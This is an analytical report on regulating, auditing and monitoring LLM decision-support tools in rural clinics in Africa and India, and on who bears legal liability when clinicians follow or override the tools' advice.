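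SAHPRA states that every such device needs its authorisation, but it has not started registering individual devices. For now, a company needs an establishment licence, which includes a list of the devices it makes or imports. Software will probably fall into the two higher risk classes if it directly influences decisions and a mistake could seriously harm a patient. For these classes, the applicant should show prior approval from Australia, Brazil, Canada, the European Union, Japan or the United States, or prequalification by WHO. This is awkward for developers of tools for rural African clinics, who may have no other reason to seek approval there. Developers who can't meet a requirement may ask whether the best available information is enough.

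Rwanda's procedure is more detailed. Rwanda FDA's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025) took effect on 11 December 2025, although the published copy still has a placeholder for its document number. A developer who wants to run a clinical trial must first apply, with ethics clearance and insurance for the participants, and needs a separate authorisation to sell the software. Two assessors review the application, which the agency aims to process within nine months. Registration lasts five years.

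The level of scrutiny depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how the software contributes to the decision. For critical conditions, software that informs a decision is in category II of four, software that drives it is in category III, and software that diagnoses or treats is in category IV. A tool for many conditions goes into the highest category that applies. Primary care clinics occasionally see a child with meningitis, so a general treatment-planning tool would be in category II at least. A red window that the clinician must acknowledge arguably drives the decision, though a developer might prefer to describe its advice as only information.

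Rwanda FDA also asks for proof that the test data were not part of the model's training data. This is hard to provide for an LLM, because suppliers rarely disclose their training data. Testing the model on cases that local clinicians wrote after its training ended would solve the problem.

Kenya's position is less settled. *The Pharmacy and Poisons (Registration of Health Products and Technologies) Rules* (Kenya Law, 2022) are binding. According to *Kenya Medical Device Regulations*, a summary of the law by the company RegDesk, the definition of a medical device includes software. The Pharmacy and Poisons Board is adding a guideline for medical software, but reports differ on its status. In April, The Star (2026) reported that the Board had published the guideline and now required developers to prove their software was safe and accurate. *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software*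 (Ouma, 2026) called it draft guidance, and in May *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that the Board was still drafting the rules.

Penda's 2025 study had approval from the health ministry, the Digital Health Agency, Nairobi County and an ethics committee, and it also had a national research licence. These approvals covered a study and would not permit the sale of the tool.

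Since April 2020, India's Medical Devices Rules have covered software intended for diagnosis or treatment. Either the national regulator, CDSCO, or a state authority issues the licence, depending on the risk class. Nigeria's regulator, NAFDAC, registers medical devices but does not appear to have published rules on LLMs as specific as South Africa's, so a developer would need to ask NAFDAC how it classifies the tool.

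| Country | What binds | What advises or is unsettled | Is LLM advice to clinicians a device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Medicines and Related Substances Act, company licence | SAHPRA's 2025 notice on AI | Yes, once adapted to a medical purpose |
| Rwanda | The 2018 law that gives Rwanda FDA its powers | Software guidelines, which applicants must follow in practice | Yes, if the software has a medical purpose |
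| Kenya | Registration rules of 2022 | Software guideline, apparently still a draft in May 2026 | Probably |
| India | Medical Devices Rules | CDSCO's guidance on medical software, issued as a draft in October 2025 | Probably |
| Nigeria | Registration of medical devices | How NAFDAC treats LLM tools | Unclear |

In 2024, WHO published non-binding recommendations on large multimodal models, which can take in images or speech as well as text. It asks governments to assign an agency to assess and approve these models for health care. Once a model is in large-scale use, WHO recommends that independent auditors examine it and publish the results, broken down by type of user. SAHPRA, South Africa's health products regulator, leaves most of the monitoring to the manufacturer but can inspect the records.

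### What an audit can prove

If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen visits and find no serious harm, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of finding none would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The shortcut 3/n, where n is the number of visits reviewed, gives the same limit.

A single clinic with the African average of 12.5 patients a day would need 240 working days to see 3,000 patients. A limit of 1 serious harm in 1,000 patients is less reassuring for a large programme. A thousand such clinics would see 12,500 patients a day, so the audit would be consistent with up to 12 serious harms daily. This limit holds only if reviewers recognise every harm. If they recognise half, it rises to 1 in 500.

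Frequent errors need fewer records. Suppose reviewers read 200 and find harmful advice in 7.8%, the rate in the Kenyan safety review. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.078 × 0.922 ÷ 200) = 0.037

or 3.7 percentage points either way, so the true rate is probably between 4.1% and 11.5%. The range is wider if the records come from only a few clinicians.

An audit of 200 records can show that harmful advice is common, but it is too small to measure most changes in the rate. If two such audits found rates of 7.8% and then 4%, the 3.8-point drop would be within the margin of error of 4.6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 7.8% to 3.9%, reviewers would need about 560 records in each audit.

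The audit sample of visits must be random and include visits that the tool marked green. Reviewers should also read the record of every death and every emergency referral, but leave these out of the percentage of visits with harm, because including them would make harm look more common than it is.

### What to log, and who reads it

Penda's managers could see the note sent to the model, the colour it returned and the final record for more than 8,000 checks a day. A rural clinic's log should contain the same things, along with

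- the version of the model and of its standing instructions
- whether and when the advice appeared on the screen
- what the health worker changed, and why she overrode a red alert
- every reply that failed or came late
- how the patient was doing later, if anyone phoned.

A record of what appeared on the screen might have shown whether the clinician saw the alerts for the infant who died in Penda's study. Such records also show who had access to the tool, which mattered in the Kenyan trial after a settings error briefly gave it to some of the comparison group.

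*Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* calls for dedicated staff to monitor an LLM's output for errors, bias and changes. A clinic with two nurses can't spare one for this, but a clinician at the district hospital could review records for a group of clinics. At an assumed five minutes each, 200 records would take about 17 hours. The reviewer should not work for the supplier, and preferably not for the organisation that runs the tool. Penda's own audit found no harmful advice and the later safety review found some, but the two may have defined harm differently.

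A monthly review is too slow for a dangerous error, so a nurse also needs someone to phone the same day. The South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA) wants manufacturers to encourage reports of erratic advice even when no patient has been harmed. But community health extension workers in Kano reported almost no errors, though many of them later said the LLM had made some, so a lack of reports is not a reason to skip the audit.

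### When to switch the tool off

A programme should agree on its stopping rules before launch, when nobody yet has a bad result to defend. For example, staff should switch the tool off if its advice may have contributed to a death, if it shows one patient's advice in another patient's record, or if the log stops working. The person on call needs the authority to do this without waiting for a committee or the supplier.

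A limit on harmful advice is harder to apply. Suppose the programme tolerates harmful advice in up to 5% of visits, and an audit finds it in 16 of 200, or 8%. The confidence interval starts at about 4%, so the audit doesn't prove that the tool exceeds the limit. Waiting for proof would leave a probably unsafe tool in use, but switching it off after every bad sample could remove advice that prevents more errors than it causes. A reasonable compromise is to turn off the kind of advice with the most errors, such as drug choices, and immediately review several hundred more records.

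### When the supplier changes the model

AI Consult can run on any general-purpose model, which Korom and colleagues present as an advantage because Penda can easily replace GPT-4o with a better or cheaper one. But a new model can change any of the advice, so the results of audits of the old model no longer apply.

Regulators expect developers to control such changes. SAHPRA advises them to lock the version at licensing and to notify the regulator before making significant changes. Rwanda FDA requires developers to apply to vary the registration after a software upgrade or algorithm change, and may reassess the tool. LLM suppliers move faster than these procedures. By the time Korom and colleagues wrote up their study, OpenAI had released three models stronger than GPT-4o. A supplier could easily release a better model within Rwanda's nine-month period for a new application.

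If the US Food and Drug Administration approves a developer's plan for future changes to a tool, the developer can make those changes without a new application. SAHPRA, South Africa's regulator, has no formal equivalent yet but encourages developers to prepare such plans and discuss them with it. A plan would specify what may change, what will stay the same and which tests the new version must pass.

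For an LLM, the tests could start with the local written cases. The new model could then run silently on the same notes as the old one, and reviewers could focus on visits where the two differ in colour, drug or referral. This takes time, so the contract should fix the model version and require the supplier to give several months' notice before withdrawing it. The clinic can't switch back to the old model after it is withdrawn, even if the new one is worse.

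### When the connection fails

Clinicians must be able to tell when a check has failed to run and when it has found no problem. AI Consult at first showed nothing when it found no problem, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Penda solved this by adding a green tick. In a clinic where the network often drops out, a blank screen is still ambiguous, and a "not checked" message would be safer.

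When the connection fails, the nurse needs a backup, such as paper guidelines or a rule-based system stored on the tablet, and enough practice to use it. The software can save her notes and send them when the connection returns. By then the patient may have gone home with the wrong drug, so someone has to be responsible for phoning the family if a late reply is red.

### Horizon1000

OpenAI and the Gates Foundation have published very little about monitoring for the largest planned rollout in African clinics. In OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026), they commit $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, and aim to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and the surrounding communities by 2028, an average of $50,000 per clinic. The programme starts in Rwanda, with a pilot planned in more than 50 clinics, iAfrica reports. According to EMPHNET's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*,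 Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria will follow. Six months after the launch, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) still described the 1,000 clinics as a plan and reported no results.

OpenAI promises to learn openly and to measure success by what improves care for patients and health workers. Its announcement does not name an outcome, an independent auditor or a condition for stopping, so nobody outside the programme can yet check whether the monitoring is adequate. A detailed plan may exist, and Rwanda FDA's guidelines would presumably apply to any tool that advises on treatment.

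Visits with AI Consult took at least as long as visits without it in both Kenyan studies, and auditing the tool would add work. The evidence so far offers little support for Bill Gates's hope, reported by EMPHNET, of making health care "twice as efficient".

A separate programme, Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH), may fill part of the gap. Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation are giving it $60 million to evaluate such tools in low- and middle-income countries. Citizen Digital's *APHRC joins Ksh.7.7B global initiative to strengthen AI in health across Africa* reports that EVAH began in February 2026 and will run for three years. J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) RFP* invites studies of decision support for frontline workers. Scotland's International Development Alliance's *Poverty Action Lab Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH)* describes two kinds of grant, one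 for studying how safely a tool works early in its rollout and one for measuring its impact.

These correspond to the supervised rollout and the trial, but EVAH supports evaluations only where researchers apply for and win funding. A clinic in Horizon1000 could therefore have a tool for years without being part of any such study. Three-year grants also cannot pay for audits that must continue as long as the tool is in use.

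## Who is responsible when a clinician follows or overrides the advice

Even a well-audited tool will sometimes contribute to a patient's injury, and the family may then want compensation or a ruling on who was at fault. In many countries, judges would decide the case under negligence law. They would probably look first at the health worker and her employer, whether she followed the advice or overrode it. No court appears to have ruled on a clinician who followed or overrode an LLM's advice, so lawyers have to reason from general principles and experiments with mock jurors.

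### What a patient has to prove

To prove negligence, a patient must show that the health worker owed him a duty of care, that she breached it by giving care below the legal standard, and that the breach caused his injury. She owes him this duty once she starts treating him. A bad outcome alone does not prove negligence, because patients also die after good care.

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains the two cases in which English courts set the standard of care. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. The standard is that of an ordinary competent member of the same profession, so a court should compare a clinical officer with other clinical officers, not with a paediatrician.

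The *Bolitho* addition matters where bad habits are common. In the ePOCT+ studies, clinicians giving usual care prescribed antibiotics in about 70% of visits. A clinician who overrides an alert about an unnecessary antibiotic could point out that most of her colleagues would have done the same, but that may not be an adequate defence. Elgujja's *Reconstructing Medical Negligence for AI-Driven Care* describes a Nigerian disciplinary case, *Medical and Dental Practitioners Disciplinary Tribunal v. John*, in which the tribunal rejected a defence based on habit rather than science.

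### Eight combinations of advice and response

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) sorts the possible cases by whether the AI recommended the usual treatment or an unusual one, whether the advice was right for the patient, and whether the doctor followed it. It assumes a choice between two treatments, so a doctor who rejects advice to give the usual treatment gives the unusual one. The table shows the likely results under American law.

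| The AI's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment, right for the patient | No injury, not liable | Injury, probably liable |
| Usual treatment, wrong for the patient | Injury, probably not liable | No injury, not liable |
| Unusual treatment, right for the patient | No injury, not liable | Injury, probably not liable |
| Unusual treatment, wrong for the patient | Injury, probably liable | No injury, not liable |

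In all four cases with an injury, the doctor's legal liability depends on whether they gave the usual treatment, not on whether the AI was right. A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits is therefore safest giving the usual treatment every time and using the AI only to confirm it. In a well-equipped American hospital, this could lead doctors to ignore AI advice that would improve on usual care.

The conflict is smaller in a rural clinic because many of the most useful alerts recommend what the national guidelines already recommend, such as referring a child who can't drink. A nurse who follows such an alert is giving standard care and is also legally safer. But clinics often can't do what the guidelines recommend. Courts usually take available resources into account, so a nurse should not be liable for omitting a blood test that her clinic has never had, though she might still be liable for not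 telling the family where to get one.

The grid also leaves out some common situations. It has no cell for clinicians who follow only part of the advice behind a red alert, as most did in the Kenyan trial, or for a false green, where the software gave no advice to follow or override.

### When using AI becomes normal

The legal standard depends on what competent clinicians do, so it can change as they adopt AI. A doctor who follows unusual advice that turns out to be wrong could then argue that competent colleagues also rely on the tool. A doctor who overrides unusual advice that was right might become liable. HealthExec reports that Price and colleagues expected the defence to come well before the new liability. American courts also protect doctors who follow a respectable minority of their profession, so those who stick to older methods would probably be safe for some time.

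Berz argues that a tool's accuracy alone should not oblige a doctor to follow its advice. In her view, that duty could arise only if the doctor may lawfully use the tool for the patient, an authoritative body has endorsed the tool, and the doctor can understand the reason for the recommendation in clinical terms. Even then, a doctor who overrode the advice would not automatically be negligent, but would need a reasoned explanation.

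An LLM can meet the last condition more easily than many prediction models because it can write a reason beside each alert. But a fluent reason may not be the real cause of the recommendation, and it is only as good as the note. Endorsement is further off, since the health ministry approved Penda's 2025 study only as research, which is much weaker than a national guideline for clinicians to use the tool.

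Even if consulting AI software becomes normal in Nairobi, it may remain rare in clinics without a reliable internet connection. A court should not expect a nurse in such a clinic to have consulted software she couldn't reach.

### A clinical officer overrides a correct alert

In an invented case, a mother brings a five-month-old boy to a rural health centre in Kenya with a cough and fever. He has stopped feeding, and his oxygen level is 86%. The clinical officer thinks he has a cold. The AI tool displays a red window recommending oxygen and immediate referral, but the officer closes it and sends him home, where he dies of pneumonia that night.

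The clinician owed the boy a duty of care, and she probably breached it. Under WHO's guidelines, an infant who can't feed needs urgent referral, with or without software. The alert makes her position worse because she can't claim that nobody warned her. A good reason, such as the mother's refusal to travel, could still excuse her. If the alert window never appeared, she didn't override anything, and the clinic or the supplier would have to explain why it didn't appear.

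The family must also prove causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that referral would more likely than not have saved the boy. Suppose that of 100 infants this ill, 30 die if they go home and 10 die if they go straight to hospital. If an infant died at home, the chance that referral would have saved him is 20/30, or 67%, which is enough. If 18 rather than 10 die in hospital, the chance is 12/30, or 40%, and the family loses even though the clinical officer made the same mistake.

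Distance can have the same effect. If the family had only an even chance of reaching the hospital that night, the 67% would fall to about 33%. Few of the children whom nurses referred for admission in the ePOCT+ studies reached a hospital within a week, so many rural claims could fail for this reason. A court would look at evidence about this family rather than an average, but there might be little such evidence.

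A doctor who supervises the clinical officer has a duty to delegate sensibly and to answer promptly when she calls. He would probably not be liable for a visit that nobody told him about. If the system also sent him the red alert and he ignored it, he would have breached his own duty.

The clinic's owner usually has to pay for an employee's negligence at work, even if the owner did nothing wrong. The owner can also be at fault, for instance if it gave the clinician 70 patients that day, never trained her on the alerts or left the oxygen cylinder empty. The supplier owes much less here, since its advice was correct. The family could argue that she had got used to closing alerts without reading them because so many were trivial, but this would be hard to prove.

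### A CHEW follows a wrong dose

In a second invented case, a CHEW in rural Nigeria treats a 10 kg girl with a severe infection whose family can't take her to hospital. The software recommends injections of 75 mg of gentamicin, an antibiotic, twice a day. Each dose is right for her weight, but she should get only one a day. The CHEW follows the advice for five days. The girl survives but loses some of her hearing, a possible effect of too much gentamicin.

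The health worker followed unusual advice that was wrong, so under the grid she is probably liable. But the grid describes doctors. She should be compared with a competent CHEW, and a judge would want to know whether one would have noticed the error. If the correct dose was in a manual on her desk, she probably should have checked it. The case against her is weaker if the clinic had no manual or she had never used the drug before, though she might have been wrong to use an unfamiliar drug at all.

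Causation is also uncertain, because some severe infections, such as meningitis, can cause deafness. The family would need evidence that the extra doses, rather than the illness, caused the deafness.

The supervising doctor's responsibility depends on what he decided. If he approved the tool for choosing injectable drugs without testing its doses, he took a risk on behalf of every CHEW who used it. The clinic or ministry should make reasonable checks of the software before buying it and give staff a way to verify doses. If it did nothing about an earlier report of the same error, it would be more clearly at fault than the CHEW.

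The error came from the software, so its supplier seems the natural party to pay, though several parties can share that role. One company trained the LLM, another may have written the standing instructions, and someone at the clinic may have added the drug list. At Penda, the employer wrote the instructions for a model that OpenAI supplied. A family can find out whose mistake it was only if the log shows what each party contributed.

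A court may hold missing logs against whoever should have kept them. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, which Berz cites, an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements, so the English Court of Appeal judged the worker's evidence more favourably. A Nigerian or Kenyan court could use the same reasoning if a clinic had deleted the record of what the CHEW saw on her screen, though English decisions would not bind it.

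### Kenya, Nigeria, India and China

Kenya inherited the English law of negligence, and its courts draw on English cases. The country appears to have no statute on who pays when a clinician acts on AI advice. Ndolo, Muchiri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Corporate Governance 2026* that Kenya's AI Bill would require an organisation's management to assess risks and effects on human rights and to keep records. Parliament had not passed the bill when they wrote. A clinical officer also answers to her professional council, which can take away her licence even if no family sues.

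Nigerian courts use the English approach too. Elgujja finds that the main health statutes, including the National Health Act of 2014, are written for human decision-makers and do not mention algorithms. He sets out three duties: the clinician's duty to the patient, the institution's duty to choose and supervise software properly, and the developer's duty to make it safe. In his view, Nigerian law recognises only the first. That leaves the CHEW in the gentamicin case exposed to liability, although the institution and the developer had more power to prevent the error.

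*Negligence by Design*, a Nigerian legal commentary published on Mondaq, argues that a provider who finds an app hard to use should not use it with patients, and is liable if she does and someone is harmed. In serious cases, the negligence could be a crime. This standard is harsh on a community health extension worker whose employer requires the app.

Suing is difficult in practice. Elgujja notes that independent expert witnesses are scarce in Nigeria, so a patient often needs help from an insider. A family that has trouble paying for transport to hospital is unlikely to hire a lawyer and a software expert. For many rural health workers, discipline by an employer or professional body is probably a greater threat than a lawsuit.

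India's Supreme Court adopted the *Bolam* test in *Jacob Mathew v State of Punjab* (2005) and required gross negligence for a criminal conviction. Under the Consumer Protection Act of 2019, patients can also bring claims before consumer commissions, but the Act excludes free services, so many patients of free public clinics would have to use the ordinary courts. The Act makes manufacturers liable for defective products, though it is unclear whether advice from software counts as a product.

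India's Telemedicine Practice Guidelines of 2020 allow AI to assist a registered doctor but not to counsel patients or prescribe. The doctor has to deliver the final prescription. This rule keeps responsibility with the doctor in remote consultations but offers little guidance for a clinic where no doctor takes part.

China's Civil Code makes a medical institution liable when a patient is injured through the fault of the institution or its staff. A patient injured by a defective medical device can claim from the manufacturer or the institution, without first having to work out whether the village doctor or the software company made the mistake. It is less clear whether an incorrect suggestion makes software "defective".

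China also restricts AI prescribing. National trial rules on internet care require the treating doctor to issue the prescription personally and forbid automatic AI prescriptions, according to techlife.app's *It Is Strictly Forbidden To Use Artificial Intelligence To Automatically Generate Prescriptions*. Hunan province's healthcare security administration has banned AI-written prescriptions, according to Hunan Provincial Government's *Hunan Bars Use of AI to Prescribe Medicines* (2025). The ban covers internet hospitals, and all electronic prescriptions must come from doctors certified under the province's medical insurance system. Beijing, Shanghai and Fujian had issued similar bans since 2022, as Global Times' *Banning AI from prescribing medicines aims to safeguard people's health* reports.

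These rules do not appear to forbid software, like the system in Anhui, that suggests a drug or checks a prescription the doctor has written. They may also be easy to satisfy without careful review. A doctor who approves 75 AI drafts a day with one click each has formally issued every prescription but may have considered very few of them.

### What courts have decided so far

The closest ruling, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, comes from Alabama and concerns older software. A family sued over a death after a clinic used a heart disease screening program. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, the court did not hold the developer liable because its licence left the final interpretation and diagnosis to the clinic. The law firm suggests that developers can reduce their risk by stating in marketing and training that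 AI should not replace medical judgement.

A contract clause can move much of the risk from the company that built the tool to the people who use it. The patient never agreed to that clause, and a nurse in a rural clinic may never have read it.

Other American cases are at an early stage. Two patients claim that TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the nose and sinuses, contributed to injuries that caused strokes. Its maker, Acclarent, which had added AI functions to the system, denies the claims. In September 2026, a Texas appeals court refused Acclarent's request in a dispute over redactions in documents. The Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat stresses that the decision concerned access to evidence and did not find that the technology had injured anyone.

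*Winters v. OpenAI* could test whether the supplier of a general chatbot is liable under product law. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* warns that the arguments in the case could also create risks for clinics that use such tools. But the case is still pending and does not involve a clinician deciding whether to follow advice, so it may settle little about the responsibility of the clinical officer or the CHEW.

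### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2020), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how ordinary people might judge such cases. Each person in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults read one of four scenarios, in which an AI recommended standard or nonstandard care and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in all four, and participants judged the doctor's liability.

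When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, accepting or rejecting the advice made little difference to their judgement. These results differ from the grid, in which a doctor who follows unusual, wrong advice is probably liable and one who overrides it to give usual care is probably not. Many lay people seem to think it reasonable to follow either the AI or normal practice.

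In *AI and Increased Medical Liability?*, Tacconelli, Stremitzer and colleagues repeated the experiment with Americans and found the same pattern. They found almost the same one in a country with a civil-law system, where courts rely more on written codes than on earlier judgments. This is some evidence that the result is not purely American, but the evidence does not extend to Kenya or Nigeria.

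A later experiment was closer to the case of the sick infant. More than 1,300 participants judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality, according to *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025). Among participants judging a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, 72.9% sided with the patient. The figure was 78.7% for a missed lung cancer that the AI had flagged. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that participants sided with the patient less often when the AI had also missed the abnormality.

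Participants were also more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. A doctor who ignores an alarm that is usually false looks less careless than one who ignores a reliable alarm. The AI's error rate could therefore help or hurt a rural health worker who overrides its advice. In Kano, about 40% of the recommendations with a clear direction were unhelpful, which would support a CHEW who had overridden one. In the Kenyan trial, experts rated 92% of the advice behind red alerts as safe and appropriate, which a lawyer could use against a clinical officer who had closed the alert window.

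How a clinic uses the tool can also matter. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study in which the same research group asked mock jurors about a radiologist who read a scan either once or twice. Checking the result a second time could make jurors less likely to think the doctor had fallen short. Radiologists may struggle to find time for a second check, and a nurse with patients waiting would too.

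All these participants knew that the patient had been harmed, and those who read that the AI had flagged the missed bleed or cancer also knew that the AI had been right. Such hindsight also affects real trials. But few American malpractice claims reach a jury, and real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case before deciding. In Kenya, Nigeria and India, judges decide negligence claims without juries. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how the public assigns blame than of how a court in any of these countries would rule.

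### Should the clinician always stay responsible?

Many doctors and insurers hold the treating clinician responsible, whatever the software recommended. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, written from an insurance perspective, advises clinicians to examine the patient first and record why they agreed or disagreed with the software. Medical Economics (2025) describes focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, who generally accepted final responsibility when using AI, though some wanted to share it if they had followed the system's instructions properly.

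Holding clinicians responsible even when they follow the software's advice has advantages. The clinician can see the patient, and she may know that a child is limp or that a mother can't pay for a test. If following the software were a complete defence, she would have less reason to use this knowledge. The family would also have nobody nearby to hold to account, only an overseas company protected by disclaimers in its contract.

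The argument works best for an experienced surgeon with time and colleagues, and is much weaker for a CHEW who can't check the recommended dose. CHEWs in Kano followed unhelpful recommendations almost as often as helpful ones, and threatening them with lawsuits would not teach them to tell the two apart. The threat might lead them to follow every alert, because ignoring one looks bad afterwards, or to refer every doubtful patient, which costs rural families money and makes them miss work.

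Blame also tends to fall on the person closest to the patient. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, whom Bettelheim quotes, found that people consistently considered doctors more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They argue that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people see the operator as in control. Asharq Al-Awsat argues that supervision is real only if the clinician understands the tool's limits and has the time and authority to reject its advice.

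It would be fairer to judge health workers by what they could reasonably have checked. The clinical officer could see that the infant wasn't feeding, so holding her responsible makes sense even without the alert. The CHEW could have checked the gentamicin interval if she had a manual, but she could not have found an error in the software's instructions or known that the supplier had changed the model. The clinic and the supplier should be responsible for those problems, which they can also correct for every patient at once.

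This rule is harder to apply than the simple one. Lawyers would argue about what the clinician could have checked, and a clinic might claim that a manual was available when it was locked in a cupboard. But judges already decide what a competent person would have noticed, and they could do the same here.

### Sharing the cost of harm

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, wants laws that protect doctors from liability if they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. The association also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If an employer requires doctors to use a particular product, the association wants the employer or the vendor to be responsible for its errors.

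The association represents doctors, so it has an obvious interest in the shield, but its point about compulsory use is sound. That point applies even more to a CHEW, who has less power than an American doctor to refuse a tool. The shield should have limits, because "as intended" could come to mean clicking through each screen, which would protect a clinical officer who never looked at the infant.

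Some suppliers already accept part of the risk. Digital Diagnostics, an American company whose AI system detects eye disease caused by diabetes, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for injuries the system causes. Accepting liability is easier for the supplier of a product with one narrow use than for the supplier of an LLM that nurses can consult about any illness.

Strict liability would make a supplier pay for injuries from a defective product without the patient having to prove negligence in its design. The patient would still have to prove a defect, and since every LLM makes some mistakes, a court would need to decide how many make it defective. Elgujja instead proposes a "standard of reasoned justification", under which courts would consider whether the evidence supported using the tool, whether the decision was logical, whether the patient had a real choice and whether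 the institution had proper oversight. This would bring the clinic's conduct into the case, but a patient would still need a lawyer and experts.

A no-fault scheme would pay injured patients from a fund without deciding who was to blame. Health workers might report errors more freely, which would help in places like Kano, where they reported almost none. The scheme would still have to distinguish injuries caused by care from the effects of the illness. Suppliers would also have less reason to prevent errors unless those with worse records paid more into the fund.

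Nobody yet knows what such a fund would cost. If it paid $5,000 for each serious injury and one occurred per 100,000 visits, it would need 5 cents a visit, about as much as running the LLM in the Kenyan trial. Even if reviewers recognised every harm in that trial, its data are compatible with a rate as high as about one injury in 1,560 visits, which would cost $3.20 a visit. A ministry would have to start with a guess and adjust the payments as it learned of injuries.

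For most rural programmes, it is probably more practical for the clinic's owner or the ministry to compensate the patient first and then recover the money from the supplier if the software was at fault. China's Civil Code puts institutions in a similar position, and the arrangement spares a family from suing a foreign company. It depends on a contract that makes the supplier carry insurance valid in the country, hand over its logs after an injury and pay for errors that the health worker could not have detected. Some suppliers will refuse such terms or raise their prices, and a ministry that buys the tool without those terms should set aside money for claims.
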